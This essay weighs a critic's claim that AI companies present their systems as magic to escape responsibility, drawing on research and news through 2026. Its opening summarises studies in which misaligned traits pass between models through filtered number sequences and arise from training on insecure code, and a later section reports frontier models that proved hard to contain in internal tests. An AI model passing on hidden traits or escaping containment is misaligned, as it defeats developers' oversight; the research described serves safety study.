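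Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, report an even harder case. They told one model to prefer owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but numbers and punctuation, then trained a second model on the result. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. They repeated the experiment with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. The second model still gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models.

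The effect depends on the two models starting out the same, or nearly so. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, a small enough training step on anything the first model produces will move the second model towards the first. The training data contains no mention of owls.

Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in many ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists experiments that used incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless or unrelated data. Researchers do not agree on the cause. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), one group found features inside models that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and control the behaviour. Another group found that different kinds of bad training lead to much the same internal change, perhaps because behaving badly in general is a more stable solution than behaving badly in one area.

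Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both explanations and argue that the effect is predictable. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training examples in the model's internal representations. After training, questions closer to the examples tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The form of the examples also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the effect by about half on average.

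The behaviour therefore has an order, and Williams is right that calling such a system magical, as a salesman would, explains nothing. Li and colleagues can estimate which questions a harmful dataset will affect most. But a developer would still have to know that the dataset was harmful, and nobody could tell that by looking at the owl numbers.

This evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of Williams's claim. In each experiment people chose the training, and when they changed it the behaviour changed too, so a developer cannot attribute the result to the machine alone. But the word "exactly" is too strong, because a system can learn things that the people training it did not intend and could not have found in the training material.

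The word "we" is also a problem. Williams has just said that companies work their magic on the public without its input, and people who had no input can hardly have taught the systems anything. Perhaps Williams means that everyone's writing and past decisions go into the data but a few companies choose what to do with it, so the public would be a source of the lesson without being responsible for it.

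The owl numbers also complicate the wish for transparency, because a company could publish all of its training data and outsiders would still not see what a model would learn from it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety tests may have to examine where models and their data came from, as well as how the models behave.

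## Whether hidden workings lead to belief and hype: evidence up to 2026

Since 2023 Williams has continued to criticize AI companies but has mostly stopped calling their work magic. In UNC Charlotte's list of Williams's publications, no title after "Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic" mentions magic. Newer titles cover subjects such as disability, the environment and the humanities' place in technology research. They include *Scholars are Failing the GPT Review Process*, a five-page 2024 article that Williams later cites alongside the story of a student who had ChatGPT rewrite their work to "sound more white". Religion has lasted longer as a theme, and in 2024 Williams gave a talk at Emory University that was advertised in Pitts Theology Library's *Religious Belief and Practice in the Age of AI*.

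*On Bullshit Engines' Politics* (Williams 2026), a book chapter, gives the fullest later version of the argument. It is built around Langdon Winner's 1980 article "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Winner's best-known example is the low overpasses that Robert Moses built over New York's parkways. Buses could not fit under them, so residents without cars, many of them Black or Puerto Rican, had more trouble reaching the beach. Critics reply that buses had other routes, or that Moses probably did not intend the effect. Williams answers that people build their values into things whether or not they mean to. This is a firmer basis for blaming AI companies than sorcery was, because it doesn't require that the companies have put anyone under a spell.

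Williams also borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care what the truth is. Williams calls language models "bullshit engines" because they produce whatever answer a user is statistically likely to accept, true or false. The chapter repeats the essay's complaint about power without responsibility and the phrase "willful occultation", but leaves out the djinn and the curse. It mentions magic only in one sentence and one footnote, both of which refer to Williams's other work.

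The chapter adds one religious example, the Israeli military's use of a system called "the Gospel" to choose targets in Gaza and Lebanon. Williams argues that such a name makes the output seem infallible, even to atheists, but offers no evidence that officers trust the system more because of it. The English association of "gospel" with truth may also not carry over to the Hebrew name, Habsora, which can also mean simply "the tidings". Psychologists could test the idea by giving two groups the same recommendations under different names.

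### Who finds AI magical

The most direct evidence on whether ignorance makes AI seem magical comes from marketing research. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) report four surveys in which respondents expected the people who understood AI best to be the keenest to use it. Tully and colleagues then compared countries and ran six further studies, which generally showed the opposite. In a survey of American undergraduates, for example, those who knew less about AI were more likely to use it for their assignments.

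The researchers traced the difference to a sense of magic. People who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. For tasks that did not seem to need these qualities, such as interpreting test results, people who knew more were keener on AI.

This supports part of what Williams suspects. It also fits Williams's claim, in the Future Worth Thinking About post *Failures of “AI” Promise*, that people resist AI more as they learn how it works and how much water and energy it uses. Williams would dislike the conclusion Tully and colleagues draw, that companies may gain by aiming their products at people who know little about AI and by keeping the aura of magic.

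But the people who found AI magical tended to rate it as less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did, and to find it a bit scary. A worshipper normally credits a god with more power than a sceptic does, so their reaction seems closer to enjoying a conjuror's show than to worship. "Magical" here also has its everyday meaning of wonderful and hard to explain, as in Clarke's adage, rather than Williams's broader one. The main comparison is between people who already differ in what they know, so it cannot show that a course on neural networks would reduce anyone's awe.

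*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), by Eunhae Lee, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, came closer to measuring belief. The researchers gave 238 people invented predictions about their own behaviour, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Participants who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the other two kinds. Those who believed in the paranormal or viewed AI favourably tended to rate the AI predictions higher, but the researchers found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were less likely to believe them. Part of the correlation may arise because some people give high ratings to whatever an experimenter shows them. Even so, the result makes it harder to assume that people's reasons for accepting an AI's prediction are quite different from their reasons for accepting a horoscope.

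Both teams studied differences between users, and neither changed how much anyone could find out about a particular system. A user's ignorance differs from a system's opacity. Someone who has never heard of a neural network may be awed by a program its makers understand completely, while an engineer may know exactly how a model was trained and still be unable to explain one of its answers. Publishing the workings would help the first person only if that person read and understood them, and it might not help the engineer at all.

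People can evidently treat a machine as a confidant even when its workings aren't hidden. There was nothing mysterious about how ELIZA, a program mentioned in Williams's chapter, worked, yet people told it their deepest secrets. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT in the 1960s as a parody of a psychotherapist, in a few hundred lines of code. He later recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it, although she had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program.

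To test Williams's suspicion properly, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same system, explain it to only one of them, and measure awe, trust and willingness to object to a bad decision. Willingness to object matters most, because Williams worries about people submitting to a system, and someone can be delighted by a chatbot's poems and still be ready to contest a refused loan.

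### "Blessed by the algorithm"

In the 2023 essay, Williams cites Beth Singler in a footnote on marketing as ritual. Singler's *"Blessed by the Algorithm"* (2020) instead examines tweets in which people used that phrase about their own luck. Some had seen something good in their feeds, written a post that spread widely, or received good jobs through a gig-work app, and one had found an empty row on a long flight. Singler reads the tweets as signs of an implicitly religious way of thinking about AI, and as evidence against the idea that technical progress makes societies secular. Her wider fieldwork includes new religious movements that mix hopes for technology with religious ones.

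The tweets show that people readily use religious language for algorithms and that their readers understand it, but the tweets are weak evidence that anyone believes an algorithm can bless them. An atheist may say "thank God it's Friday", and the traveller with the empty row may have meant only that the flight was lucky. Collecting tweets by their wording also leaves out people who had the same luck but didn't describe it in religious terms, so the sample can't show how common the attitude is.

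A joke can still reveal something about its teller's position. A driver whose income depends on a ranking that the company will not explain has good reason to talk as if she were dealing with a moody deity, and she may be complaining when she does. Such a complaint would support Williams's point about power without showing any faith. Drivers' behavior would be better evidence of belief than their tweets. If they keep up small routines meant to influence the algorithm after seeing in their own records that the routines make no difference, they are much closer to people who perform a rain ceremony.

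### When the experts call it magic

Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford had already made an argument very close to Williams's in their 2020 paper *Enchanted Determinism: Power without Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence*, which Williams's essay does not cite. They start from Max Weber's idea that modern people are "disenchanted" because they assume they could master anything by calculation. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is calculation on an enormous scale, yet its experts cannot fully explain why it works so well, and some call it magical or alien.

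Campolo and Crawford argue that this combination of accuracy and mystery protects developers. An accurate system seems to have found a fact about the world, and it is hard to question how when its workings are mysterious. One of their cases is a study that claimed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Readers who accept that the machine detects something humans cannot may not ask whether it is responding to grooming or camera angles, or whether anyone should build such a thing.

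Campolo and Crawford explain enchantment mainly by technical opacity, whereas Williams puts more weight on people who "hide their true goals". Their account therefore better explains why some experts are in awe of systems they built themselves, even though these experts, unlike the users Tully and colleagues studied, know a great deal about the technology. Williams says more about whose knowledge could correct this awe and about where it comes from, tracing it to much older stories about angels, spirits and perfected humans. Both accounts infer the effect on the public from what experts and companies say, so neither shows how many people are enchanted.

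*In Algorithms We Trust* (Schradle, 2020), an essay in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, uses the word "magic" more literally. Schradle takes the definition from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who held that religion treats nature as if it were human, while magic treats human actions as if they were part of the workings of nature. By this definition, the roboticist Hans Moravec was thinking magically when he predicted that human minds would merge into a network and turn the inhabited universe into computation. Schradle also compares Frazer's "secret sympathy" between distant things with quantum entanglement, in which measurements on separated particles are correlated in ways that classical physics cannot explain.

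The essay wrongly treats quantum computers and neural networks as the same kind of black box. Observing a quantum computation can ruin it. An engineer with access to a neural network can record every number at every step without affecting the result, but has difficulty understanding those numbers.

Schradle is more useful on motives. The religion scholar Robert Geraci had suggested in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that researchers talk of salvation partly because it attracts funding. Schradle replies that Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky had successful careers that did not depend on their prophecies. This is a fair warning to Williams, who tends to explain grand claims by what the people making them stand to gain. Some of these people are probably sincere, though they may also be raising money. Schradle mainly questions the boundaries scholars draw between magic, religion and science, while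 Williams asks who is harmed and whether they agreed to it.

### What companies hide and what nobody knows

In the chapter, Williams gives an example of what looks like deliberate concealment. From 2022 onward, AI companies said it was infeasible to mark AI-generated text so that others could recognise it. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a tool that marked text by slightly adjusting the model's choice of words, and that the marked text could be recognised with 99.9 percent accuracy unless someone had heavily edited it. Williams concludes that when companies call a safeguard "impossible", the public should expect them to complain later that it is merely difficult and expensive.

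The case is less clear-cut than this suggests. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had described the method in a public lecture in 2022 and said that a prototype existed. OpenAI later explained that people could evade the marking, for example by running the text through another model, and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Williams has a similar worry about software that is supposed to detect AI text. But "infeasible" was the wrong word, because OpenAI had built the tool and decided not to release it. The public learned only from a newspaper how well the tool worked and that the company had been withholding it.

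Technical opacity is a different problem, and honesty does not solve it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, and that the team is turning from that goal to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These researchers have full access to the models and good reason to want an explanation. A company that says it cannot fully explain its model may therefore be telling the truth, in which case a disclosure law could not make it provide a full explanation.

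Williams can reply that using such a system is still a choice. The bank that turned down a loan applicant could have used a short list of published criteria, or paid a loan officer, instead of using software it could not explain. Because nobody can explain the software, the bank cannot give the applicant a full answer, but it is still responsible for choosing to use it.

That reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't justify banning everything unexplained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and their patients' results justified doing so. Outsiders can judge an opaque system the same way, by measuring what it does without understanding how it works. Donald Bowen and colleagues did this in 2024 by giving language models real mortgage applications and varying the applicant's race and credit score. Williams reports that the models recommended approval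 for 95 percent of white applicants with low credit scores and for less than 80 percent of comparable Black applicants.

Bowen and colleagues also found a remedy that Williams does not mention. When they told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank. A lender would be unwise to rely on this instruction indefinitely, since a new model might respond differently. But the experiment shows that a bank could find and reduce this kind of discrimination without knowing how the model works, so opacity is no excuse for failing to check.

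### Responsibility when the claims are true

Williams's complaint about hype assumes that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, but by late 2026 some very grand claims were accurate, including the claim that AI models can solve problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, along with two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

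These results count against two claims in the chapter, which discusses events only up to 2025. Williams writes that AI systems always "point to the past" because they learn from old data, and that they are unsuited to telling us what might be. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the proof was not in the data. Williams also holds that relying on a model is dangerous because it generates text without regard to truth. This matters less in mathematics, because Lean rejects a faulty proof however persuasive it sounds.

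Most of the decisions Williams worries about have no such checker. No program can confirm, line by line, that an applicant deserved to be refused a loan or that a suspect is the man in the video. Hype can therefore survive when people draw a false conclusion from a true statement. For example, a salesman might cite a famous theorem to sell tenant-screening software, but the buyer needs to know how the software has treated tenants, which can't be learned from the theorem.

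Williams's argument about responsibility does not depend on companies exaggerating what their systems can do. A company that sells a weak system as a strong one is to blame for misleading people. If the system is as strong as the company says, the company is not misleading anyone about its power, but it has more to answer for and its denial of responsibility is worse, because the system can do more harm.

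The other half of the complaint is that developers disclaim control. Axios came close to describing this in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). It reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer think the strongest can be safely released. A cynic could call these claims advertising, since describing a product as too dangerous to sell can make it sound impressive.

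The companies' conduct makes that explanation less convincing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A company loses sales by holding back a finished model, and one that only wanted to sound powerful could issue the warning and still sell the model. But Anthropic set the length of its own delay and continued smaller-scale research, which limited the sacrifice.

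The delay also helps Williams's case in one respect. A company that can postpone a model by six weeks could postpone it by a year or decide not to build it. Its engineers may be unable to predict everything the model will do, but its managers control whether it exists and who may use it, so they cannot treat its behaviour as something that merely happened to them.

Withholding a model does not provide the openness Williams wants. Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Doing so would also prevent outsiders from running even the kind of test that Bowen and colleagues ran on mortgages on models from the companies where a failure of control would matter most.
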